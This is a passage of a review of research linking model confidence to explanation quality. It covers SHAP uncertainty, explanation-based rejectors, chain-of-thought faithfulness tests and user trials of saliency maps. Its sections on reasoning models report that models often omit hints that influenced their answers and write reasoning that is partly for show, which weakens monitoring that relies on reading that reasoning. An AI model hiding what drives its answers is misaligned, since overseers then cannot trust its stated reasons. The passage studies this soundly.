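High confidence and a stable explanation can also occur together when the input is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a forest has learned to tell two varieties of rice apart by length. All the grains in its training data were between 5 and 8 millimetres long, and those above about 6.5 belonged to the longer variety. If the forest is then given a pebble 30 millimetres long, the pebble exceeds every tree's cut-off near 6.5. Every tree therefore votes for the longer variety, with 100% confidence and zero variance. Adding a little noise to the pebble's length leaves it far above every cut-off, so the explanation is perfectly stable as well.

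The pebble fits the correlation that Mikriukov and colleagues found, since its low variance goes with high stability. But it contradicts their interpretation that explanations are unstable where the model lacks knowledge. A user could not tell from either number that the model had never seen anything like this object.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) points out that a deep network's softmax confidence has modest success at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When it failed in the paper's experiments, the main cause was that the network's final layer represented unfamiliar inputs much like familiar ones, and extrapolation of the kind in the pebble example mattered less.

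Ensemble disagreement is also a flawed measure of what a model doesn't know because it can change with the ensemble's design. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) trained groups of ten random forests on the same small problem, with between 1 and 64 trees in each forest. The more trees each forest had, the less the ten forests disagreed, even though the training data hadn't changed, because averaging more trees smooths out their differences. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested two standard ways of separating data noise from lack of knowledge and found that neither succeeded.

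Distance from the training data may be a better guide, since it would flag the pebble. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports that one such measure, the Mahalanobis distance, reflected lack of knowledge but was uncorrelated with disagreement among human labellers, which the benchmark used as its measure of data noise.

### Choosing the explanation by the type of uncertainty

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that uses both types of uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds the explanation and tells the user that the model lacks training for this case. If only data noise is high, it gives a counterfactual. If both are low, it gives SHAP values.

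One of their measures of epistemic uncertainty is based on the training examples nearest to the input. It assigns some weight to each class and some to "any of these classes", which gets more weight where training examples are sparse. For two classes, a weight of 0.9 on "either" gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.9 bits. Unlike the variance of the trees, this measure can be high where every tree agrees.

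The evidence for withholding explanations is thin. Zhu and colleagues plot how many explanations their rule would reject at each threshold, but they don't compare the quality of the rejected explanations with that of the rest. They also show the most uncertain case from each of two datasets. One is a piece of glass with an unusual composition, whose values for the two features SHAP ranks highest are far from the training data. The other is an unclear handwritten digit with an unhelpful counterfactual. Both examples are plausible, but extreme cases can't show where to put the threshold.

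Their correlations concern data noise instead. They computed SHAP values for a classifier that predicts by a vote among the seven nearest training examples, and measured the instability of those values with a Lipschitz score on ten small datasets. With the neighbour-based measure, data noise correlated positively with instability on seven of the ten. After they rejected the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the correlation rose on eight datasets and stayed the same on two. The largest change was from −0.31 to 0.52, on a dataset of 178 wines (not Wine Quality).

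That improvement depends on the uncertainty measure. When uncertainty was estimated with a random forest, rejecting the same share of cases raised the correlation on only four datasets and lowered it on five. The results also do little to separate lack of knowledge from low confidence. A 4–3 split among the neighbours means both high data noise and low confidence in the prediction, so the correlation may again be between confidence and stability.

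The relation was reversed for counterfactuals. Zhu and colleagues used the nearest training example of a different class as the counterfactual, and rated closer ones as better. Counterfactuals were closer where the data were noisier on all ten datasets, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.89 for the neighbour-based measure. This is nearly true by construction, since a mixed neighbourhood contains an example of another class. But it means that an uncertain prediction can have both an unstable list of important features and a very good counterfactual.

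### Softmax confidence against epistemic uncertainty

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) compared epistemic uncertainty with ordinary confidence as predictors of explanation quality, using text rather than tables. They explained the correct predictions of five language models with four gradient methods, and scored each explanation by its agreement with the words people had highlighted. They then correlated this score with the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when confidence is low, and with the entropy under MC dropout, their measure of epistemic uncertainty.

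| Dataset | Correlation with softmax entropy | Correlation with MC dropout entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | −0.21 to 0.12 | −0.37 to 0.04 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.25 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.26 to 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

The ranges cover all combinations of model and explanation method, on unaltered text. On the two larger datasets, explanations agreed *more* with people when the model was less sure, by either measure of uncertainty, and neither measure was clearly the better predictor. Epistemic uncertainty had a stronger negative correlation on SST-2, but that dataset had only 62 annotated reviews, and only two of the 20 correlations for epistemic uncertainty were individually statistically significant.

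MC dropout entropy may not have measured lack of knowledge separately from data noise. If it is the entropy of the average output, it includes both, which would explain why the two columns are so similar.

Marjanović and colleagues suggest that models trained on noisy text, such as tweets, become better at finding the important words when their confidence is low. The scoring could also explain the positive correlations. Even a random ranking of words scores higher when people have highlighted more of the text, and people may have highlighted more words in the texts that were difficult for the models. Controlling for the share of highlighted words would test this.

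The researchers also replaced or misspelled up to 95% of the words. When they included these altered texts, the correlations on SST-2 were all negative, and stronger for epistemic uncertainty (−0.07 to −0.38) than for softmax entropy (0.00 to −0.15). This is some evidence in favour of epistemic uncertainty, but pooling texts with different amounts of noise creates the same problem as in the tabular study.

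### Estimating the uncertainty of the explanation itself

A more direct approach is to estimate how uncertain the explanation is and show that to the user. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed versions of LIME and SHAP, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that do this. SHAP values can be computed by fitting a linear model, as in LIME, and the Bayesian versions treat the fit as a statistical estimate:

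$$y=\phi^{\top}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right),$$

where $z$ is an altered copy of the input, $y$ the classifier's output on it, $\phi$ the attributions and $\pi_x(z)$ a weight that is larger for copies that matter more to the fit. The error $\varepsilon$ allows for the classifier not being linear. Each attribution then comes with an interval, for example 0.3 ± 0.1. If the intervals of the top two features overlap a lot, the user knows not to take their order seriously.

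Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 altered copies and treating the result from 10,000 copies as the truth. An ideal 95% interval would contain the truth 95% of the time. BayesLIME's intervals contained it 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the data, and BayesSHAP's 88% to 98%.

The method can also estimate how many more copies it needs for a given precision. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many copies in total. The number needed varied between inputs, from 200 to 5,000 for images of one handwritten digit at the loosest precision tested. This estimate is a more direct guide to how much computation an explanation needs than the classifier's uncertainty is. More copies will steady an explanation if its intervals are wide, but not if the model's behaviour changes with slight changes to the input.

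Slack and colleagues prove that the intervals shrink to zero as the number of copies grows without limit. The intervals therefore measure the explanation method's sampling error, not the classifier's lack of knowledge. The pebble's attributions could have very narrow intervals, because the forest gives the same output for every copy that is still longer than the cut-offs. The error term $\varepsilon$ doesn't vanish with more copies if the classifier is far from linear around the input. It can therefore show that a list of attributions is too simple a description, but it would be close to zero for the pebble.

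## Rejecting predictions because the explanation is poor

Many systems withhold a classifier's prediction when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This would also keep the worst explanations away from users if confidence closely tracked explanation quality. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) found that confidence was a weak guide to explanation quality, and that on one dataset higher confidence went with worse explanations.

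One proposal is to judge the explanation itself and withhold the prediction if the explanation is poor. A classifier that recognises pneumonia by a metal marker on the X-ray can be accurate and confident, so a rule that rejects only low-confidence predictions would accept its predictions.

### Training the rejector

The system has three parts. A predictor $f$ classifies the input $x$, an explainer $e$ produces attributions for the prediction, and a rejector gives the explanation a quality score $\phi$. If the score is below a threshold $\tau$, the user gets neither the prediction nor the explanation:

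$$m(x)=\begin{cases}\text{reject}&\text{if }\phi(x,f,e)<\tau,\\ \big(f(x),\,e(f,x)\big)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

REX, the training algorithm by Stradiotti and colleagues, starts with a set of explanations and measures the stability and faithfulness of each. For stability, it runs the explainer ten times on the same input and averages the correlations between the results. For faithfulness, it combines two tests, which check that the model's output changes a lot when features with non-zero attributions are changed and hardly changes when features with zero attributions are.

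Next, each explanation must be labeled good or poor, which people normally do. They can also flag individual features whose attributions look wrong, and REX uses these flags to create extra training examples. For example, if someone labels an explanation poor and flags the attribution for age, REX makes several copies that keep the label and the attribution for age but add random noise to the other attributions. The rejector learns from these copies that age was the problem. If the explanation is labeled good despite the flag, REX adds noise only to the flagged attribution, since it evidently didn't make the explanation poor. The extra examples improved the results by only about 2% on average.

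REX then trains a small classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), to predict the label from the attributions, the faithfulness and the stability. The classifier's output is the score $\phi$. The threshold determines how many cases go to people. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest basing it on how many cases those people can handle or on the share of poor explanations in the training data.

The rejector isn't given the input, which is a limitation because the same attributions can be sensible for one input and absurd for another. For example, distance to the goal should raise a soccer player's chance of scoring only when the distance is short. When the researchers gave the rejector the input as well, it usually did worse, which they attribute to the small number of labels.

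### Tests with simulated judgments

The main experiments used a linear SVM on five tabular datasets, with explanations from KernelSHAP, an approximate version of SHAP. The SVM used synthetic breast cancer records to predict whether a patient would need surgery (iknl), and brain-wave measurements to predict whether a person was asleep (sleepstage). In the other three datasets, it predicted the gender of a person in a photograph from a list of attributes such as "smiling" (celeba), a person's income (adult), and whether a defendant would reoffend (compas).

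The researchers simulated people's judgments of the explanations instead of collecting real ratings. They counted an explanation as good if it was outside both the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10%, and was plausible according to a list of features for that dataset. The list for sleepstage contained four ratios of brain-wave power that should matter, while the list for compas contained sex and race, which should not. An explanation was plausible if it treated more than half of the listed features correctly, giving non-zero attributions to relevant features and zero to irrelevant ones.

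REX was compared with four other rejectors. One used confidence, measured as the difference between the two class probabilities. Two used novelty, measured as the distance of the input or of the explanation from earlier examples. The fourth used an adapted version of PASTA, a score that predicts how people will rate an explanation. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) developed PASTA for images in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*.

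With the simulated judgments, REX had the highest AUROC for telling good explanations from poor ones on all five datasets. A variant of the experiment used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instead of the feature lists to judge plausibility.

| Dataset | Poor explanations (feature lists) | REX (feature lists) | REX (language model) | Confidence (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iknl | 33% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
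| sleepstage | 60% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| celeba | 33% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| adult | 27% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| compas | 43% | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Confidence had similar AUROCs with the feature lists: 0.62 on iknl, 0.24 on sleepstage and 0.58 on adult. On iknl it was almost as good as REX, but the predictor there was barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 55%.

REX's near-perfect results on adult and compas are inflated by the way the labels were made. The faithfulness and stability labels come from applying cut-offs to two numbers that REX receives, and the plausibility label is determined by the attributions, which it also receives. REX therefore only had to learn the rule linking its inputs to the labels. When the language model judged plausibility instead, REX's AUROC on compas fell from 0.99 to 0.70. Confidence does not contain the information used to make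 the labels, so the comparison exaggerates how much better REX would do than confidence with real judgments.

On the sleepstage dataset, an AUROC of 0.24 means that the prediction with the poor explanation had the higher confidence in 76% of pairs. Rejecting the most confident predictions would therefore have given an AUROC of 0.76, practically equal to the 0.77 for REX. Confidence predicted explanation quality well on this dataset, but in the opposite direction from the one the rejector relies on. A hospital would need its own labelled explanations to use this, because it wouldn't know the direction in advance.

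Confidence seems to be more closely related to stability and faithfulness than to plausibility, at least on some of the datasets. In further tests, the researchers raised the share of explanations that failed for being unfaithful from 5% to 20%, and did the same for the share that failed for being unstable. The AUROC of confidence rose from 0.59 to 0.68 on iknl and from 0.65 to 0.76 on celeba, but fell from 0.28 to 0.22 on sleepstage. The two increases fit the earlier evidence that explanations of low-confidence predictions tend to be less stable.

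### How many poor explanations get through

The clearest figures come from the first version of the paper, where the method was called ULER and its labels covered only plausibility. The researchers trained a random forest as a stand-in for the human expert, and called an explanation poor if it correlated weakly with the forest's explanation of the same case. Averaged over eight datasets, ULER let through about 27% fewer poor explanations than a confidence-based rejector and about 31% fewer than random rejection. So the confidence-based rejector let through only about 5% fewer than random rejection.

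On sleepstage, rejecting predictions by confidence was probably worse than rejecting them at random. The highest rejection rate in the experiments was 25%. At that rate, random rejection would leave 60% of the remaining explanations poor, the same as before, while the worst possible choice, rejecting only predictions with good explanations, would leave 80% poor. Confidence ranked most pairs the wrong way round, so its result was probably between 60% and 80%.

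At that rate, even a perfect rejector would leave 47% of the remaining explanations poor, because there are too many poor ones to remove. The researchers suggest setting the rejection rate to the share of poor explanations, which here would mean withholding 60% of all predictions. The hospital might then do better to fix the predictor or change the explainer.

All these results are about the quality of the explanations that users see. They don't show whether the remaining predictions were right more often, which the chest X-ray study at three hospitals examined.

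### Soccer fans as judges

Stradiotti and colleagues also collected real ratings. They trained a model on 21,337 shots from four European soccer leagues to predict the probability of a goal from five features, including the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position. They then explained its predictions for 1,050 shots from the Italian league.

The researchers recruited 175 people who watch and play soccer. Each person rated 30 explanations, and each explanation got five ratings. Participants first saw a diagram of the players' positions with the predicted probability of scoring, and said how far they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the explanation, which used arrows to show features that raised or lowered the probability. They rated, from 1 to 5, how far it was "consistent with how you would explain the predicted probability of scoring", and could flag features they thought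 the model had used incorrectly.

The researchers dropped 26 participants for reasons such as failing attention checks or giving every explanation the same score. They also removed explanations whose ratings varied too much, leaving 718 of the 1,050. An explanation counted as poor if its average rating was below 3.

On these ratings, ULER had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.51 for the adapted PASTA score. In the March 2026 revision of the paper, which introduced REX, confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. REX did significantly better than every competitor there too.

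An AUROC of 0.63 is still low, and the researchers blame the subjectivity of the task. But they had already removed the third of the explanations that people disagreed about most. A deployed rejector would have to score those too, and many of them may have no right answer to learn.

Human ratings have been hard to predict for images too. Kazmierczak and colleagues asked 24 trained annotators an almost identical question about explanations of image classifiers. A single annotator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the most common rating. The best version of the PASTA score, trained on thousands of these ratings, reached only about 0.50 on new images and explanation methods.

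### Faithful explanations of strange reasoning

The soccer fans could not check what the model had used, so their ratings measure plausibility. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), such ratings can penalise faithful explanations.

In one of the soccer examples, the goalkeeper's distance from the goal line lowers the predicted probability. The model may have learned something true here, since goalkeepers often come out to block the shooter's view of the goal. But a fan might rate the explanation as poor, because a goalkeeper who has left the line leaves more of the goal open. If enough fans did so, REX would learn to withhold such explanations, even though they accurately described a sensible model.

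More seriously, the compas labels can mark an accurate explanation as poor. The list contains only sex and race, so an explanation treats more than half of the features correctly only if it gives both an attribution of zero. If the model gives a defendant a higher risk of reoffending partly because of his race, and KernelSHAP reports this accurately, REX learns to withhold the explanation.

This may be the right outcome for the defendant, since a person will decide his case instead. Stradiotti and colleagues chose the labels to prevent discriminatory reasoning and would presumably count this rejection as a success. But an auditor who saw only the accepted cases would find hardly any explanations that mentioned race, and could conclude that the model ignored it. She would need to see the rejected explanations too, but the definition of the system doesn't provide for that.

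Many of the explanations that the benchmark counts as poor failed only on plausibility. The tests for faithfulness and stability each failed 10% of explanations, so at most 20% could be poor for either of those reasons. On sleepstage, 60% of explanations were poor, so at least two-thirds of the poor ones failed on plausibility alone. On compas, more than half did.

The revised method takes faithfulness into account, which helps against explanations that are plausible but wrong about the model. A faithful explanation of strange reasoning can still fail, because an explanation must pass all three tests to count as good.

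Stradiotti and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They say their rejector should supplement the usual ones, so that a system withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong as well as those with poor explanations. They also suggest correcting biased models by adding the rejector's score to the training loss, but a model might instead learn to produce acceptable explanations while relying on another feature that correlates with race.

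Kazmierczak and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they optimised explanations for human approval. They changed RISE, which averages random masks, to favour masks with a high PASTA score. When they ignored the classifier's output entirely, the heat maps began to highlight areas unrelated to the classifier's behaviour. When they instead computed several explanations of each prediction and kept the one with the highest PASTA score, average faithfulness rose slightly, from 0.058 to 0.063. Choosing among explanations of one prediction is safer than choosing among predictions, because it doesn't hide any of the model's decisions.

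*Selective Explanations* (2024) also keeps every prediction. It starts with quick explanations from a program trained to imitate a slower method, and predicts which of them will be poor. For those inputs, it runs the model more times and combines the results with the quick explanation. In tests on language models and tabular classifiers, this improved the worst explanations. This helps when the explainer is inaccurate, but if the model relies on race, a more accurate explanation will only show this more clearly. Because REX already measures faithfulness, a system built on it could recompute unfaithful explanations and send faithful but implausible ones to an auditor.

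## Language models: confidence and the reasons they write

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) of a text. It can classify an input and write out its reasons without a separate explanation method, but nothing guarantees that those reasons reflect the computation behind the answer. Written reasons have no constraint like the one on SHAP values, which must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, so a model can write a fluent paragraph in support of any answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision.

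The order of the answer and the reasons also matters. If the model writes its reasons first, a format called chain of thought, they become part of the text from which it predicts the answer, so they can affect it. If it writes them afterwards, they can only justify an answer it has already given. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought.

### Several confidences for one answer

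Researchers have measured a model's confidence in at least four ways, which can give different results. Suppose a model answers B to a question with four options. It gives the token "B" a probability of 60% if it has to answer immediately and 99% if it reasons first. Asked for its confidence as a percentage, it writes "80%". When researchers run it ten times with random sampling, it answers B seven times, for an agreement of 70%.

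The 99% is the hardest to interpret, because if the reasoning ends with "so it must be B", the next token is almost certain to be B, whether or not the argument was any good. The written percentage is also hard to interpret, because the model may have produced it together with the rationale. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gives this warning about its own experiment, in which models stated their confidence after reasoning. The measures also disagree with one another, as *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found when it applied three estimators, one of them based on repeated sampling, to the same reasoning.

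### How to test written reasons

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. They recorded a model's answer to the original question, then asked again with either a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option or fake metadata listing that option as the answer. When the model switched to the suggested option, they used a second language model to check whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer; merely mentioning the professor didn't count.

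This test covers only answers that a hint can change. A model that starts out 99% confident will rarely switch, so most of the switched answers probably come from questions the model was unsure about. A low disclosure rate is therefore weak evidence about confident answers.

Another test alters the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, did this in four ways. They kept only the first third of the reasoning, replaced every character with a dot, swapped one word for its antonym, or rewrote the first three-quarters and let the model finish. If $z$ is the probability of the original answer after the original reasoning and $z'$ its probability after the altered version, their main score is

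$$\log z-\log z'.$$

A fall from 99% to 30% scores 1.19. A score near zero means the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning. The test measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, but that reasoning could still leave out something that influenced the answer.

A third kind of test edits the question. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks whether the explanation names the concepts that most affect the answer. For example, a model might reject a job applicant and cite a lack of experience. If adding ten years of experience doesn't change the decision but changing the applicant's gender does, the explanation is unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead gives the explanation to other models, which predict the first model's answers to altered questions. With the best models' explanations, the predictors corrected about a third of their mistakes,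 so the explanations contained information about how those models decide.

Editing tests, like deletion tests, can make the quality of explanations appear to vary with confidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that removing a comma can change a language model's output. If an irrelevant edit lowers the log-odds of an answer by 0.5, it reverses the answer if the log-odds start at 0.2 but not if they start at 5. No sensible explanation would mention the comma, so only the unsure answer's explanation looks unfaithful, even if the two explanations are equally good. Scores based on correlation have a related problem. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which covers 75 models, found that these scores are highly sensitive to how wordy the explanations are and to the distribution of the edits' effect sizes.

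### Checking the explanation against the text

In an early study, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested whether models' explanations were true, which is easier to check than whether they were faithful. They gave models a few worked examples followed by a new question. One of their datasets, SYNTH, consists of short invented texts about people's jobs and who knows whom, with questions such as "Who hangs out with a student?" They called an explanation factual if its claims matched the text, and consistent if the answer followed from the explanation.

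When InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered first and explained afterwards, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were factual. The reported percentages imply that its answer was right in 120 of the 129 cases with a factual explanation and in only 17 of the 121 others. This makes sense because the text doesn't support a wrong answer, so the model has to make up a fact to justify one.

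When the model explained before answering, the factuality of its explanation was a weaker sign that the answer was right. About 67% of answers with factual explanations were right, compared with 35% of the others. The model could state true facts and then give an answer that didn't follow from them, and only 64.8% of these explanations were consistent with the answer.

To correct InstructGPT's errors, Ye and Durrett went through its five most probable answers in order and accepted the first one with a factual explanation. On SYNTH, this raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%, so the explanations helped identify many cases where the most probable answer was wrong.

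On realistic data the gains were smaller. For e-SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset from the earlier text experiments, they trained a small correction model on the class probabilities $p$ and a score $v$ for how many of the explanation's words appear in the first sentence:

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(W[p;v]+b).$$

With 128 labelled examples, accuracy was 68.5% using the explanation score, compared with 65.4% for a correction based on the probabilities alone. With 32 examples, the explanation score didn't help (64.2% with it, 64.4% without).

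Heat maps added almost nothing to confidence in the three-hospital study. Written explanations probably did better here because they made claims that a program could check without knowing the right answer. That advantage disappears when the explanation relies on outside knowledge. Checking may also be less useful with better models, which make fewer false claims. A more capable model, text-davinci-002, gave only 21 non-factual explanations for 250 SYNTH questions when it explained first. Those explanations were still a warning sign, since only four of the 21 answers they accompanied were right.

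### Hints on easy and hard questions

People hope to monitor reasoning models by reading their reasoning, which makes it more important to know whether that reasoning is faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic planted six types of hint in questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's account in *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it. Disclosure was also less common on GPQA, the harder set, than on MMLU.

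Young applied the same six types of hint to 12 openly available models and 498 questions from the two sets. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but about 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer would miss most of the disclosures.

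Other results on difficulty suggest the opposite. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models disclosed hints most often on GSM-Hard and MATH-500, two sets of maths problems. The paper suggests that complex tasks may lead models to justify their reasoning by citing the hint.

Even a consistent difference in disclosure between easy and hard sets would be weak evidence about confidence. A model can be certain of some GPQA questions and guess on some MMLU ones, and the sets differ in subject as well as difficulty. The difference could therefore come from the kind of question, just as a correlation on chest X-rays can come from mixing types of finding. Ruling this out requires comparing individual questions.

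### Comparing question with question

Resck and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing four models on up to 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. They expected models to rely more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer, as may happen in a language with little training text. On questions that mainly test knowledge, swapping one word of the reasoning for its antonym affected the answer's probability in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba cases.

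The models relied more on their written reasoning in languages where they were less confident. Across the eight languages, the correlation between the average log-probability of the answer and average reliance on the reasoning was −0.97. Among questions within a language, however, the correlation averaged −0.01, so using the strong correlation between languages to judge a single answer would be misleading. The same pattern appeared across 216 combinations of measures and tasks, where the absolute correlation averaged 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them.

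The absence of a relation within languages is less certain than it appears. The median answer probability was 1.00, so confidence varied little, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Resck and colleagues also measured confidence after the reasoning, when an answer can reach 100% either because the model could recall it from the start or because the reasoning led to it. Testing their hypothesis requires separating these two cases. Finally, the models produced valid reasoning and answers for only 35% of Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of English ones.

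Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, did find a relation within datasets. They split each response into steps and used a strong language model to work out which earlier steps logically support the answer. They then measured how much the answer's probabilities depended on the supporting steps and how much on the others. The unfaithfulness of the answer is the share of this dependence that comes from the other steps:

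$$\frac{D_{\text{other}}}{D_{\text{other}}+D_{\text{support}}}.$$

Across five models and three datasets of maths and multi-step questions, this share had a rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.80 with the entropy of the answer tokens, which is high when the model is unsure. Confident answers were therefore more faithful by this measure. But the unfaithfulness of the reasoning as a whole was not clearly related to the answer's entropy.

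Part of the correlation may come from how influence is measured. $D_{\text{other}}$ is a divergence between two sets of answer probabilities, one computed with all the steps and one with only the supporting steps. If the other steps add 0.5 to an answer's log-odds, an answer at 50% rises to 62%, a divergence of 0.030, while an answer at 99.3% rises to 99.6%, a divergence of 0.0006. The same change in log-odds therefore counts about 50 times as much when the model is unsure. Consistent with this, $D_{\text{other}}$ alone correlated even more strongly with entropy (0.48 to 0.88) than the share did. The relation was weaker, and sometimes reversed, for earlier steps in the reasoning.

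Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between unfaithfulness and wrong answers. So even if confident answers have more faithful reasoning, users couldn't rely on a low unfaithfulness score to decide which of them to trust.

The third experiment measured confidence before the model had written anything. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) had small language models answer directly and used the entropy of the option probabilities to measure how firmly each model held its initial answer. They then gave each model another model's reasoning for a different answer. The table shows how often the model followed this reasoning.

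| Dataset | Model | Initially confident | In between | Initially unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

In every row, a model that started out confident was less likely to follow the reasoning it was given. This fits the idea behind Resck and colleagues' hypothesis and suggests that confidence measured before the reasoning is the better predictor of reliance. But a model may not follow another model's argument in the same way it follows its own.

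### Answers decided in advance

These results suggest a simple account in which a confident model settles on its answer at the start and its reasoning is for show. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this account in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. They also had another language model read the text up to the same point and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

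On MMLU, the probes could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, with high accuracy from the start, long before the reader could. On GPQA, the probes began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probes' and the reader's predictions improved as the reasoning went on. The rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1, and by 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU with similar accuracy, so most of that text wasn't needed to reach the answer.

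In one respect, though, the written reasoning reflected the model's uncertainty fairly well. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also recorded a large shift in the model's internal confidence. Responses with high internal confidence throughout contained fewer of them.

An early answer can also come with an honest explanation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of the reasoning. With QwQ-32B on GPQA, the probability of the hinted answer was high from beginning to end, even in cases where the model openly credited the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did not mention the hint in its reasoning, but the reasoning steadily raised the probability of the hinted answer, so the model did depend on the reasoning.

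When a model settles on an answer before writing out its reasoning, whether its explanation is less faithful depends on the test. The explanation will almost by definition fail a test of whether altering the reasoning changes the answer, because the model would have given the same answer anyway. It can still pass a test of whether it discloses what influenced the answer.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when a model is unsure. Wan and colleagues counted reasoning as unfaithful when it supported a different answer from the one the model finally gave, and they found more of these mismatches when the model's initial confidence was low. A confident model tends to argue for the answer it already favours, so its reasoning matches its answer even if the reasoning played no part in the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another sign of unfaithfulness,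 in which a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with different reasoning. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B and, in a separate conversation, yes when asked whether B is longer than A. A model that was sure of the lengths would be unlikely to do this.

None of these experiments tested whether how often models disclosed hints varied with their initial confidence on each question. Researchers could record the probability of each answer without a hint and before any reasoning, then add the hint and compare disclosure rates among switched answers at different levels of initial confidence. They would need to use the same hints throughout and compare questions on the same subject. Few confident answers would switch, so the experiment would have to be large, but Young's 10,276 influenced answers suggest that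 it is feasible.

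## Users: noticing bad explanations and weighing confidence

A link between a model's confidence and the quality of its explanations can help people catch mistakes only if they respond to at least one of them. In trials, users have often followed predictions despite bad explanations, and seeing the model's confidence has strongly influenced them. Most of these trials date from 2020 to 2024. They used image classifiers and models of tabular data, so they provide little evidence about the long written reasoning of today's language models.

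### Heat maps that ignored the face

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people recruited online to guess the ages of people in photographs. A control group guessed without help. Other groups saw a neural network's guess, and some of those groups also saw a saliency map made with Integrated Gradients.

The guesses always came from the same network, but the maps differed between groups. One group saw that network's own maps, which mostly highlighted the eyes, the mouth and lines on the face. Another saw maps from a deliberately flawed network, trained on photographs in which the brightness of the background indicated the person's age. These maps often highlighted the background. A third group saw random blotches near the edge of the photograph.

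| What participants saw | Average error in years | Average rating of the maps, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Guess and the network's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and the flawed network's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the network's guess made participants more accurate, but adding a map of any kind made no significant difference. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how far participants' guesses were from the network's. The bad maps didn't significantly increase this distance, even for photographs on which the network was far off. A moderate effect is still possible, since the confidence interval for random maps included an increase of up to 1.48 years.

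Some participants noticed that the maps were bad. One wrote that the network "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but followed it because the ages seemed mostly right. This was sensible, because the ages came from the accurate network and participants who ignored them would usually have done worse. The trial shows that obviously bad maps put few people off, but not whether people would catch more mistakes if a map exposed a real fault in the network that made the predictions.

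Each participant also saw only one kind of map, so those shown random maps had no good ones to compare them with. A radiologist who has seen thousands of maps from one product might more easily recognise an unusual one.

### Doctors and explanations of varying quality

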